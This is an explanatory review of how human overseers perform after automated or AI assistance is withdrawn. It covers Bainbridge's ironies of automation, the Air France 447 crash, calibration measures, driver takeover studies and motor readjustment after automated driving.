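# Human overseers after AI assistance is withdrawn: self-assessment, handover and skill retention

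## What does it mean to lose AI assistance, and how is the effect measured?

An overseer is someone responsible for work that an automated or AI system partly or wholly does, and who may have to correct that work or take it over. Examples are pilots who watch an autopilot, doctors who examine scans alongside image-recognition software, and office workers who check text from a chatbot. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have asked since at least the early 1980s how well overseers do the work themselves when the machine stops.

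Assistance can stop without notice. On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, was cruising over the Atlantic on autopilot, with two copilots in the cockpit while the captain rested elsewhere. The French accident investigators' *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (BEA, 2012) reconstructs the next minutes second by second. Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. At 2:10:05 a.m. the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control, and the copilot in the right-hand seat took the controls. Within ten seconds he had raised the nose to 11 degrees, while moving the stick sideways almost from one end of its travel to the other. In less than a minute the aircraft had left the range of conditions in which it could keep flying. A stall warning, which signals that the wings are losing lift, sounded for 54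 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. The initial loss of airspeed readings lasted about a minute at most. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

BEA found that neither copilot had received any in-flight training in manual handling at high altitude, so the evidence does not support the conclusion that they had lost this skill through lack of practice. No cockpit message identified the fault. A Paris appeal court convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter in May 2026 and held the two companies "solely and entirely responsible", according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026). Airbus said it would appeal.

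Withdrawal means any ending of assistance, whether by sudden failure (as on flight 447), planned handover or removal of the tool. Handover is the transfer of control from the system to the person, and takeover is the person's part in that transfer. Unaided performance is how well a person does the task without assistance. Calibration is how closely people's judgments or predictions of their own performance match their actual performance.

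Withdrawal also differs in extent. It can be intermittent, where the person loses the tool for some cases but still uses it for others, or full, where the person works without it from then on. Results from one may not apply to the other, because a person who expects the tool back for the next case may have little reason to relearn the work.

### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), by a psychologist at University College London, is the classic account of why withdrawal goes badly. Its examples come mostly from industrial process plants, where control-room operators keep production steady. Bainbridge uses "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances that produces the opposite of the expected result. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, describe it more bluntly as a solution that makes the problem bigger.

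The argument begins with a designer who regards human operators as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection. The operator must monitor the automatic system and, if it is not working, either call someone more experienced or take over.

Taking over requires skill, and automation has removed the daily work that maintained it. In Bainbridge's example, an experienced operator moves a process to a new level with few actions and the output settles smoothly, while an inexperienced operator makes it swing back and forth around the target. Bainbridge wrote that physical skills deteriorate without use, particularly "gain and timing", meaning how large a correction to make and when to make it. After a long spell of monitoring, a former expert may therefore control the plant like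 a beginner, and will then struggle to tell whether an odd reading comes from the original fault or from a clumsy correction. Knowledge also declines, because people recall best what they use often and learn how a plant works by acting on it and seeing what happens.

Operators also tend to take over when something has already gone wrong, which calls for unusual actions under pressure. They then need more skill and a lighter workload than average, and they are likely to have neither. Monitoring does little to keep them ready, since even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display for much more than half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. The most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human to step in, may therefore need the greatest investment in operator training, which Bainbridge called perhaps the final irony.

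Bainbridge also saw a problem that would grow with time. The automated plants of 1983 relied on the experience of monitoring operators who had once run them by hand, but later operators would never have had that experience.

The article provides little evidence for its argument. Bainbridge cited studies showing that experienced and inexperienced operators differ, but none showing that disuse turns an experienced operator into an inexperienced one. The example of forgotten knowledge is a school subject in which the reader once passed an exam. The argument is best treated as a set of predictions, several of which need separate tests.

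### Five things that can go wrong

The overseer's most immediate problem is not knowing the current situation. Bainbridge observed that manual operators came into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An overseer who must act at once has no time to do this. Researchers describe overseers as out of the loop when they have lost track of the situation, or lost practice, because the system was doing the work. A driver on a quiet road may understand the situation again within seconds, while a plant operator may need many minutes, and the crew of flight 447 never did.

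Motor calibration is the match between the movement a person makes and the movement the situation requires. It can be off even when the overseer understands what is happening. When the autopilot on flight 447 disconnected, the aircraft's flight controls also changed mode, so that the stick acted directly on roll. BEA concluded that the copilot's corrections were so large that they kept the aircraft rolling, much as Bainbridge's novice keeps a process swinging. About 45 seconds after the disconnection, he had the roll temporarily under control. Feedback can correct this kind of error in seconds or minutes, provided that the mistakes made in the meantime don't destroy the machine.

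Skill decay is the loss of a trained skill through lack of use. The deficit can persist for months, until the person practises again. The related word "deskilling" causes confusion because it has a narrow and a broad sense. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, reserves it for the atrophy of a skill that the learner once had, which excludes trainees who never acquired the skill. In its broader sense, it covers any fall in unaided performance that someone attributes to an automated aid, but that attribution needs proof.

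People may also keep the skill but put in less effort. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, cites randomised experiments by Liu and colleagues in which people who had just received brief help from an AI persisted less at mathematics and reading tasks and did worse on them unaided. A few minutes of help is very unlikely to have destroyed their ability to do arithmetic. Effort may return as soon as the stakes rise or stay low out of habit, and researchers cannot distinguish low effort from lost ability by a test score alone.

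Finally, overseers may misjudge their own ability. Those who overrate it may take over when they should call for help, while those who underrate it may leave a failing system in charge. Seeing only their assisted results encourages people to overrate themselves. In the logic-puzzle experiment reported in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants scored higher with an AI than they then did alone, so anyone who relied on the assisted scores, including the participants, would have overestimated how well they would do without it. A single unaided test might quickly correct this error, which can otherwise last as long as the assistance does.

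### Measuring calibration

To measure calibration, researchers ask people how confident they are in each answer, as a percentage, and compare the average with the results:

calibration error = mean stated confidence − proportion correct

Zero means that the person's average confidence matches their accuracy, a positive error means overconfidence, and a negative error means underconfidence. Suppose an overseer judges whether each of ten alarms is genuine, with an average confidence of 80%, and gets six right. The error is 80% − 60%, or 20 percentage points of overconfidence. Real errors can be of similar size. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* describes a 1977 experiment in which Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff asked people whether children's drawings came from Europe or Asia. Participants' average confidence was 68%, but 53% of their judgements were correct, an error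 of 15 points.

An overseer can have a calibration error of zero and still not know which of their judgements are likely to be wrong. Imagine two more overseers who each get six alarms out of ten right. Overseer A states 60% confidence every time. Overseer B states 80% on the six correct judgements and 30% on the four wrong ones, which also averages 60%. Both have a calibration error of zero, but only B can tell good judgements from bad ones and so knows which alarms to pass to a colleague. *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false* gives a simple measure of this ability, called discrimination, which is mean confidence when right minus mean confidence when wrong. This is 50 points for B and zero for A.

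Discrimination is hard to compare before and after withdrawal because the same person will seem better at it on an easy task than on a hard one, as Fleming and Lau (2014) explain in *How to measure metacognition*. Someone who was purely guessing could not pick out their correct answers, because those would be correct only by chance. An overseer whose work gets worse without the aid may therefore appear to have lost self-knowledge as well, when only the work has changed. To correct for this, Fleming and Lau express discrimination and task performance in the same units and divide the first by the second. A ratio of 0.7 means that 30% of the evidence behind the decisions is not reflected in the confidence ratings.

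The wording and timing of the question also matter. Trattner notes that a slider running from "guessing" to "certain" is not necessarily a probability scale, so subtracting a success rate from a rating on it does not establish overconfidence. *Abnormalities of confidence in psychiatry*, a review of 83 studies, distinguishes confidence in an answer already given from forecasts of later performance, because the two draw on different mental resources. An overseer deciding whether to take over has to forecast their own performance, and good calibration on past answers is weak evidence that this forecast will be accurate.

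### Three comparisons

Whether withdrawal has done harm depends on what we compare unaided performance with. In an invented example, a factory inspector finds 70% of faults before getting an AI aid, 90% while using it, and 70% after losing it. A colleague who never gets the aid also starts at 70% but improves to 78% over the same months through practice.

| Comparison (invented figures) | Reference level | Inspector after withdrawal | Difference |
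|---|---|---|---|
| The inspector's own earlier unaided work | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| A colleague who never had the aid | 78% | 70% | −8 points |
| The inspector's own aided work | 90% | 70% | −20 points |

The dramatic 20-point fall is the least informative figure about skill. The inspector is as good as before but no longer has the 20 points the aid was adding. Trattner calls this gap the "Tool-Removal Cost" and stresses that it measures what the tool contributes at that moment. The gap can appear even when people have learned. In Trattner's hypothetical example, it is 20 points, yet people who practised with AI later score 70% unaided, the same as people who practised without it and ten points above people who did not practise.

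Only a comparison with the person's own earlier unaided work can show that they have lost a skill. If the inspector had found 62% of faults after the removal, that would have been eight points below their earlier unaided result. Skill decay could explain the drop, but so could reduced effort or harder cases. The cases must be equally difficult both times, and outside the laboratory they often are not. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that critics raised this objection to a before-and-after study of AI in colonoscopy.

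Comparison with people who never had the aid deals with changes that affect everyone. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, give it an exact form, which they call the skilling effect:

skilling effect at decision *t* = average outcome if aided on every decision before *t* but not at *t* − average outcome if never aided

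The same person can't both have had AI assistance and never have had it, so researchers must assign people to the two conditions at random. If people choose for themselves, the groups may differ from the start. In the logic-puzzle experiment, participants who had asked for the AI later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked, but weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask.

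Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial in which some people always have the aid, some never do, some gain it at staggered times and others lose it at staggered times. Those who lose it undergo full withdrawal. A common alternative is to decide at random, case by case, whether the aid appears, so that withdrawal is intermittent. That design gives a biased estimate of the aid's overall effect if exposure changes people's behaviour, for instance by leading them to trust the aid too much. Of the 274 trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, only 51 dealt with such changes.

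A negative skilling effect can occur without any loss of skill, so Wang and Baiocchi are too quick to take it to suggest deskilling, if that word means losing a skill one had. The invented inspector scores eight points below the colleague but has lost no skill, having only missed the practice from which the colleague learned. A test at the first unaided decision also measures confusion that may clear within minutes. For work on checking factual claims, Trattner proposes a later test on new material, for example after 7 to 14 days, but cautions that even a one-week test does not establish effects that last for months.

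## What happens in the first seconds after control is handed back?

An overseer who takes over has to notice that something has changed, look in the right places, understand the situation, decide what to do, act, and keep correcting until it is stable. For example, a driver who is reading a message when the car sounds an alarm must hear it, look up, see that a lorry is blocking the lane, choose between braking and changing lanes, get their hands and feet to the controls, and hold the car steady without hitting anyone.

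Drivers can put their hands on the wheel while still working out why the alarm sounded, which makes the usual measure, takeover time, hard to interpret. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) defines it as the interval between the alarm, or the dangerous event itself, and the driver's first intervention. Many experimenters record an intervention once the driver has turned the wheel by 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal a tenth of the way. A startled driver can do either without having seen the hazard. The measurement also ends before the driver has stabilised the car, so someone who brakes smoothly and someone who skids off the road a second later can have the same takeover time.

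A short takeover time can be a bad sign. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers who were short of time or under heavy mental load reacted quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. A long takeover time may be harmless, since the driver may only have needed time to put down a phone. In one experiment, drivers took longer to move their arms from their previous activity to the wheel than to perceive and process the alarm.

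Researchers can test whether people understand what is going on by checking whether their actions suit the circumstances, or by asking them what is happening and what will happen next. The answers directly measure situation awareness, a person's grasp of the current situation and how it will develop.

### When a decision aid fails

Driving requires both judgement and physical control, so a poor takeover could come from a problem with either. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied a mainly mental task in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Participants made navigation decisions with help from an expert system, a program that applies rules meant to capture human expertise. They had no other task, and some had more control over the decisions than others. When the expert system failed, all participants had to decide for themselves. The researchers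 measured situation awareness and how long participants took to decide after the failure.

Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept while the system was working. Endsley and Kiris considered several explanations for the loss, including complacency and changes in the feedback people received, and judged a shift from active to passive processing the most likely. Someone who watches a program choose a route does not work through the options as they would if they had to choose.

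This is good evidence that overseers can be out of the loop in purely mental work, where poor manual skill can't explain the delay. Skill decay is also an unlikely explanation, because people have little time to forget how to make decisions during an experiment. But the result is a correlation between awareness and speed, so it does not prove that poor awareness caused the delay. The reported effect was also slower decisions rather than wrong ones. A few extra seconds matter far more when an aircraft is losing speed than when someone is planning a route.

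In slides from 2000, SA Technologies, Endsley's company, divided the problem of keeping track of an automated system into detecting that it has failed and understanding its state. A loud alarm solves only the detection problem.

### Does more automation make failure worse?

In 2014, researchers in Germany and the United States pooled 18 experiments, including this one, to test whether people cope worse with a failure when the system had been doing more for them. They defined the degree of automation by how far into the task the machine's help extends and how much authority it has at each step. In a hospital, for example, software might draw attention to abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment, or deliver the drug through an automatic pump, with each step automating more of the work than the one before.

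The researchers ranked the systems in each experiment from least to most automated and correlated the ranks with people's results. The correlation runs from −1 to +1, with zero meaning no relationship.

| Outcome as automation increases | Experiments with data | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the system works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the system breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
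| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation tended to improve routine work and worsen performance after a breakdown. The researchers called this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the tree, the farther it falls. In the expert-system experiment, the degree of automation had a correlation of −0.84 with both performance after the breakdown and situation awareness, but it made no difference to how demanding people found the work. Only five of the nine experiments with a breakdown showed a decline.

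The harm seemed greatest when systems went from informing people to choosing actions for them. In the six experiments that compared systems on either side of that boundary, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. This fits Endsley and Kiris's explanation, since people who still choose the action have to keep processing the information. However, only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, too few to support a firm design rule.

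The pooled figures are rank correlations, which show the direction of an effect but not its size, so a hospital or an airline cannot use the −0.34 to estimate how much slower or less accurate its staff would be. Most participants were students doing simulated tasks, and some researchers doubt that such experiments can predict behaviour in complex workplaces, but the three experiments with experts showed no sign of a different pattern.

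### How long do drivers take?

Far more measurements exist for driving than for any other field. According to Zhang and colleagues, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) reviewed 25 experiments and found takeover times from 1.14 to 15 seconds, with an average of 2.96. Wang and Zhou (2026) note in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* that Eriksson and Stanton also reported times from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds for takeovers that were not urgent. A minority of drivers were much slower than the rest, so Eriksson and Stanton wanted researchers to publish the full spread of times instead of a single average.

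Zhang and colleagues collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. To find out what affected takeover times, the researchers compared conditions within the same study, where other circumstances stayed the same.

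| Change in conditions | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the danger or system limit | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device in the hand | +1.33 s |
| Other traffic nearby* | +0.49 s |
| Doing a visual task, hands free | +0.29 s |
| Receiving a takeover request, rather than none | −0.58 s |
| Taking over for the second time, rather than the first | −1.00 s |
| Hearing the request, rather than only seeing it* | −1.41 s |

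*Based on five or fewer studies.

These figures are a poor guide to ability because drivers take longer when they have more time available, perhaps to check their mirrors and settle into position first. Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish how fast drivers can take over from how fast they are motivated to. The studies that compared younger and older drivers, some with average ages of about 20 and 70, support this distinction. They showed no consistent difference in takeover time, even though reactions generally slow with age.

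Of the 129 studies, 92 tested the same people under several conditions, so many of the recorded takeovers came from drivers who had already practised. The averages also leave out drivers who never reacted. Both factors make the published times shorter than those for a first, unexpected takeover on the road would be. Nearly all the experiments took place in simulators, and only five used a real car. A manufacturer that gave drivers the average of 2.72 seconds would leave many of them too little time, and Zhang and colleagues warn against deriving a safe time limit from their data.

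### Takeovers on real roads

Wang and Zhou avoid the simulator problem by studying 16,446 takeovers from ordinary driving, involving 364 drivers and 99 vehicle models. The cars had Level 2 automation, which controls speed and steering while the driver watches the road and remains responsible. Systems based on openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program, made all the recordings. In about a third of the clips openpilot was also driving, and in the rest the manufacturer's own system drove. Each clip covers the ten seconds before the assistance disengaged and the ten seconds after.

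Many takeovers are routine, such as when the driver wants to turn off the road. Wang and Zhou removed turns, lane changes, stops at lights and signs, and unclear cases, and kept 6,206 events in which the car stayed in its lane or followed another vehicle. People reviewed every one of these on video. A second round of labelling on 325 clips matched the first 79% of the time, so the sorting involved some judgement.

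In 65.6% of these takeovers where the driver braked or steered, the driver started to do so before the assistance disengaged. The median lead was only 0.08 seconds, so small errors in signal timing could change the order in some cases. Even so, these drivers had often chosen when to take over, unlike an overseer whose system suddenly fails.

The main safety measure is time to collision, the time until impact if both vehicles keep their current speeds:

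time to collision = gap ÷ closing speed

A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 5 metres per second has a time to collision of four seconds. Wang and Zhou compared the lowest time to collision in the five seconds before the assistance disengaged with the lowest in the five seconds after. In 2,031 events the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead at disengagement, and in 78.5% of these, time to collision fell lower after the human took control than it had before. In events with braking, average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

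The margin would often shrink in manual driving too, so the 78.5% cannot show how badly drivers take over. A car that closes on another at a steady speed loses one second of time to collision every second. Time to collision starts to rise only when the driver slows the car, relative to the one ahead, by more than the closing speed squared divided by the gap. In the example, that is 5² ÷ 20, or 1.25 metres per second squared. Even an alert driver who has been in control all along needs a moment to press the pedal, and the car needs another to respond, so time to collision keeps falling in the meantime.

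There is no matched comparison with similar drivers approaching similar vehicles at the same gap and closing speed without any assistance. If their margin also shrank in about 78% of cases, the handover would have added nothing to the risk by this measure, whereas a figure of 50% would suggest that the handover might be doing considerable harm. The share also depends on which events are counted. It was 62.5% across all 3,827 events with usable measurements before and after, including those in which the car was no longer closing on the vehicle ahead. The recordings also cannot show that drivers should have left the system on, since nobody knows what it would have done next.

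Other results suggest that many of these drivers understood the situation fairly well. They braked harder when closing faster, and generally harder than necessary to avoid a collision. In the closing events, half of the conflicts were over within an estimated 2.1 seconds and about three quarters within five. Wang and Zhou counted a conflict as over once time to collision had returned to its earlier level, or the car had stopped closing, for at least a second.

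They also modelled how drivers braked after 822 takeovers and applied the model to the assisted driving beforehand. In 1,887 episodes in which the car was closing on another vehicle, 308 of which ended in disengagement, drivers were more likely to take over when the car was closing faster than the model predicted. This is what we would expect if drivers step in when the system brakes later than they would. But the effect was modest, and accounting for it only slightly improved predictions of when drivers would take over.

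Some takeovers came much closer to a collision. Wang and Zhou separately reviewed 749 safety-critical cases, of which 323 involved closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead. In 40% of those, time to collision fell below two seconds after the takeover. In 97 of them, the recorded data on the vehicle ahead did not match the video, but it is unclear from the recordings whether a sensor or the software was at fault.

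The dataset contains only takeovers, so a driver who should have stepped in but didn't would appear only if the system disengaged on its own. The clips also end too early to show whether steering or following distance stays altered in the minutes after a takeover.

### Flight 447

The copilots of Air France flight 447 had to take over without warning. BEA investigators expected a crew in this position to bring the aircraft's path under control, identify the fault, and then apply the right procedure.

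| Seconds after the autopilot disconnected | Recorded event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The copilot on the right says "I have the controls" and begins to fly |
| 11 | The copilot on the left says "we've lost the speeds" |
| 13–20 | The copilot on the left reads out warning messages in a disorganised way |
| 31 | The left-hand airspeed display becomes correct again |
| 45 | The copilot on the left starts calling the captain, who is resting |
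| 46 | The continuous stall warning begins; the copilot on the right selects full thrust and raises the nose |
| 97 | The captain returns |

Judged by takeover time, this response was excellent, and within 11 seconds the copilot on the left had correctly said what was missing. But neither copilot called for the unreliable airspeed procedure, and the aircraft was climbing at up to 7,000 feet per minute and losing speed. The copilot on the left noticed the climb and asked his colleague several times to descend. His colleague lowered the nose, but not far enough, and the copilot on the left went back to trying to identify the fault.

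The captain's return shows how much understanding a situation depends on having seen it develop. When he came back, the aircraft was at about 35,000 feet, as it had been when he left, but it was now falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. He had not seen it climb to 38,000 feet and stall. BEA concluded that this made diagnosis very difficult for him, and that by then it was doubtless too late to save the aircraft.

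The recorders captured what the crew did and said but not what they thought, so BEA offers only possible reasons why the copilot kept raising the nose. He may have been absorbed in keeping the wings level, or acting on an earlier wish to climb above the cloud. He may also have believed that the aircraft was flying too fast. He later said "I have the impression we have speed" and tried to extend the speedbrakes, which is some evidence for this explanation. But he had also applied full thrust, which makes sense only if he feared flying too slowly. BEA concluded that he was combining responses to two opposite problems.

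Later writers have often cited the accident as an example of the out-of-the-loop problem. The official report gives this reading some support, since it attributes part of the crew's surprise to the contrast with a quiet cruise, when concentration is lower. But the pilots had been active in the minutes before the disconnection, discussing the weather, warning the cabin crew of turbulence and changing course to avoid it.

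The behaviour of other crews is also evidence against blaming only these two pilots' inattention. When BEA studied earlier incidents in which airspeed readings failed during cruise, it found that crews tended not to carry out the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed. Almost all those who heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant. This suggests a problem with training and cockpit design that would have affected many attentive pilots.

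The design of the stall warning made it especially hard to learn from mistakes. The computers rejected readings from the sensors that the warning depended on when measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, so during the fall the warning stopped when the aircraft was flying at its slowest. When the copilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he responded by raising the nose, and the warning stopped.

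## Do drivers' movements and safety margins readjust after automation?

A driver who sees a hazard in time and chooses the right response may still turn the wheel too far. Mole, Lappi and colleagues (2019), in *Getting back into the loop*, describe a driver who hands over control at low speed on a dry road and gets it back at a higher speed after rain. The driver may know that conditions have changed and slow down, but the movements that worked before no longer suit the way the car handles.

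Automation may also change the safety margins drivers choose, such as how closely they follow the vehicle ahead. These margins may be harder to correct than movements such as steering, because poor steering produces visible mistakes almost at once, while a driver can follow too closely for hours without anything going wrong.

### How errors correct movement

People improve a movement by comparing its result with what they intended. In the simplest standard model, which *Automatic, But Not Autonomous* (2026) applies to hand movements, a person carries one running adjustment from each attempt to the next:

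next adjustment = (retention × current adjustment) + (learning rate × error)

Retention is the share of the person's adjustment that remains at the next attempt. The error is the adjustment the situation requires minus the one the person has made, and the learning rate is the share of that error the person corrects each time.

Suppose a car's steering has become more sensitive, so a lane change takes 10 degrees less steering than before. The driver has not yet adjusted and turns the wheel 10 degrees too far. With an illustrative retention of 0.9 and learning rate of 0.4, the next attempts go as follows.

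| Attempt | Current adjustment | Error | Next adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 10° | 0 + 4 = 4° |
| 2 | 4° | 6° | 3.6 + 2.4 = 6° |
| 3 | 6° | 4° | 5.4 + 1.6 = 7° |
| 4 | 7° | 3° | 6.3 + 1.2 = 7.5° |
| 5 | 7.5° | 2.5° | 6.75 + 1 = 7.75° |

Most of the improvement comes early, when the errors are largest. With these numbers, the adjustment settles at 8 degrees, short of 10, because at that point each attempt loses 0.8 degrees to forgetting and gains 0.8 degrees from the remaining error.

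If the car returns to normal after the fifth attempt, the driver will turn the wheel 7.75 degrees too little on the sixth. Motor researchers call this reverse error an aftereffect and treat it as strong evidence that the person has changed how they plan the movement. Driving researchers use the word more broadly, for any change in manual behaviour that persists after automation ends.

Under this model, automation could be a problem because someone who is not steering makes no steering errors, so the second term disappears and only forgetting is left. If the car's behaviour changes while the automation is driving, the driver resumes steering with an adjustment meant for the old conditions.

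*Interacting Adaptive Processes with Different Timescales Underlie Short-Term Motor Learning* (Smith, Ghazizadeh and Shadmehr, 2006) found evidence that two processes adjust reaching movements. One responds strongly to errors, but its adjustments fade quickly, while the other responds weakly but retains its adjustments well. *Applied Motor Noise Affects Specific Learning Mechanisms during Short-Term Adaptation* (2025) reports that part of a newly learned adjustment faded during a one-minute pause. If steering works the same way, a driver who has just readjusted could lose part of that readjustment by handing control back to the car for a minute.

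### A change in the steering

In *Motor learning affects Car-To-Driver handover in automated vehicles*, Russell, Harbott and colleagues (2016) tested motor calibration in a real car. Twenty-two drivers took part, according to a Stanford University news report (Kubota, 2016). On each run, they drove a 15-second course on a track, a straight followed by a lane change, then took their hands off the wheel while the car drove itself back to the start. After four runs, the researchers altered the steering for ten runs, then restored it for six.

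The important change was cutting the steering ratio from 15:1 to 2:1. This ratio is the number of degrees the steering wheel must turn to turn the road wheels by one degree, so turning the road wheels by 6 degrees now took 12 degrees of steering instead of 90.

All the drivers knew about the change in advance and could try out the steering on the straight. They still wobbled the wheel, and co-author Lene Harbott says in Popular Science's *New study* that they tended to overshoot the first big manoeuvre. These errors did not make them miss the lane change.

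Russell's doctoral thesis, *Driver Adaptation to Changes in Automobile Handling Properties* (2015), gives detailed results for ten drivers who experienced the new steering ratio. On the first altered run, they differed from their normal driving on all four measures, including how often they reversed the wheel and how jerkily the car turned. By the tenth run, after about two and a half minutes at the wheel, none of the differences was statistically significant, although two averages were still slightly high.

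When the normal steering ratio returned, drivers at first turned the wheel too little. Among Russell's ten drivers, this reverse error was clear only in their timing. They reached their largest steering angle later than they had before the car was altered, but their timing was back to normal by the sixth run.

Knowing about a change evidently isn't enough to prevent the errors. Someone who has heard that the steering is more sensitive knows to turn the wheel less, but has to find out how much less by driving. In a separate test, Russell reversed the steering so that turning the wheel left sent the car right. Two of 11 drivers left the course completely on their first attempt. Some said afterwards that they had used a rule such as "steer left to turn right", which gives the direction to turn but not how far.

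Russell and colleagues also changed the force required to turn the wheel, and drivers needed no time to adjust. This suggests that they calibrated their steering mainly by how far they turned the wheel, not how hard.

The change of ratio was much larger than most drivers would experience at a handover. It was meant to imitate a change of speed, because a car turns faster for the same wheel movement when it is travelling faster. For a car with neutral handling in a steady turn:

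rate of turn for a given steering angle ∝ speed ÷ steering ratio

Cutting the ratio from 15 to 2 therefore has the same effect as multiplying the speed by 7.5, for example from 9 to 67 miles per hour. A driver who gives up control of such a car at 30 miles per hour and gets it back at 60 faces only a twofold change. Their first errors should be smaller, but in the one-state model they would need just as many attempts to halve the error.

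The experiment also had no comparison group that drove back to the start by hand, so it does not show that automation slowed the drivers' adjustment. They had certainly not forgotten how to drive. The experiment does show that people need time to adjust when a car has changed since they last drove it, as they might in an unfamiliar hire car.

Wearable equipment can produce a similar reverse error. In *Short-Term Adaptations to Lifting and Gait Kinematics* (2025), people wearing an unpowered back-support exoskeleton took shorter steps than normal. When they removed it, they took longer steps than normal, then gradually returned to their usual stride. The one-state model would predict that their stride also changed gradually while they wore the exoskeleton, but it did not, so a different process may be responsible.

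Training with an exoskeleton need not make wearers use their own muscles less afterward, either. *Exoskeleton gait training on real-world terrain improves spatiotemporal performance in cerebral palsy* (2024) found similar muscle activity in unassisted walking before and after a period of training with the device.

### Can drivers recalibrate by watching?

In ordinary driving, people can see that the car has sped up even when they are not steering. An older experiment by Held and Freedman, which Russell describes, suggests that seeing this may not be enough for them to readjust. People who looked through a distorting prism adapted to it if they moved their own arms, but not if someone else moved their arms for them.

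In *Drivers Fail To Calibrate To Optic Flow Speed Changes During Automated Driving*, Mole, Markkula and colleagues (2019) tested the same idea with 20 students and staff in a driving simulator. On each trial, the car steered itself round a bend for 10 to 12 seconds while drifting towards the outside of the road. The participants then took over for 10 seconds and brought the car back to the middle.

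People use optic flow, the streaming of the visible scene past them as they move, to judge speed. The researchers made the ground stream past 50% faster or slower without changing the car's speed. Earlier experiments had shown that drivers steer too far into a bend when the flow is too fast and not far enough when it is too slow. If drivers recalibrated to the false flow while the car was steering, they should have steered wrongly when they took over and normal flow returned.

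| When the flow was false | Difference in road position between fast and slow flow (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Manual driving only | 0.026 to 0.166 m |
| Automated and manual driving | 0.035 to 0.18 m |
| Automated driving only | −0.075 to 0.022 m |

False flow altered steering only when it was present during manual driving. Mole and colleagues infer that drivers probably did not recalibrate while the car was steering. In a real handover, drivers would therefore be unprepared for a genuine change of speed. The researchers expect a period of unstable steering like the one in Russell's experiment, which they put at one to two minutes.

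Alternatively, drivers may have recalibrated to the false flow and then back to normal flow within moments of taking over. Mole and colleagues think this unlikely because errors in such experiments develop over a few seconds. But they measured the car's position on the road, which takes time to change even if the driver steers wrongly from the start.

Also, nobody drove by hand first with false flow and then with normal flow. If the bias disappeared immediately in that case too, drivers would be responding only to what they currently saw, with no stored calibration to carry over. The inference fits the prism experiment and the one-state model, but watching false flow for about ten seconds cannot show what drivers learn from watching the road for an hour.

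A driver who has been looking in the wrong place could steer as unsteadily after a takeover as one with poor motor calibration. Drivers normally look where they are about to steer, and *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026) points out that automation breaks this link between eyes and hands. It cites an experiment by Navarro and colleagues in which people avoiding an obstacle drove less stably after taking over from automatic steering.

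### Following too closely

Time headway is the number of seconds between one vehicle passing a point and the next vehicle passing it. If two cars travel at the same speed and can brake equally hard, headway is roughly the time the second driver has to react when the first car stops suddenly.

In 2014, researchers in Germany reported that people followed more closely after travelling in an automated convoy. In a driving simulator, nineteen people manually drove behind another car for 12 kilometres. Automation then kept them 0.3 seconds behind it, about 8 metres at 100 kilometres per hour, for 33 kilometres. When the automation ended, the car in front pulled away, and the drivers chose their own distance for another 12 kilometres.

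Drivers' average headway fell from 2.7 seconds before the automation to 2.1 seconds after it. At 100 kilometres per hour, this shortened the gap from about 75 metres to 58. The effect size was 0.87 standard deviations, which researchers usually regard as large. Some participants followed at 0.5 seconds, which would leave almost no time to react.

Long drives can change behaviour even without automation, so the researchers also tested 22 people who drove by hand throughout. Their headway increased over the drive. Both groups wandered more within their lane as time went on, so automation probably didn't cause that. The researchers added the manual group later and tested it at a different university, so the comparison is weaker than a randomised one. But in the automated group, headway was shortest soon after the convoy and returned to roughly its last pre-convoy level over about 10 kilometres,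 or six minutes, a pattern that is hard to explain by tiredness.

Louw, Goncalves and colleagues (2021), in *Do drivers change their manual car-following behaviour after automated car-following?*, tested whether the gap kept by the automation affects how people follow a car manually afterwards. They recruited 32 people to drive on an urban road in a moving-base simulator, and analysed data from 28. Participants first followed a car manually. They then had four automated drives of about five minutes each, two with a 0.5-second headway and two with a 1.5-second headway, and drove manually after each one.

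Average headway fell from 3.78 seconds in the first drive to 2.7 seconds after automation. It fell by 1.25 seconds when the automation had kept the shorter gap and by 0.9 seconds when it had kept the longer one. Gap length explained about 16% of the variation not explained by the other factors (partial eta squared = 0.158).

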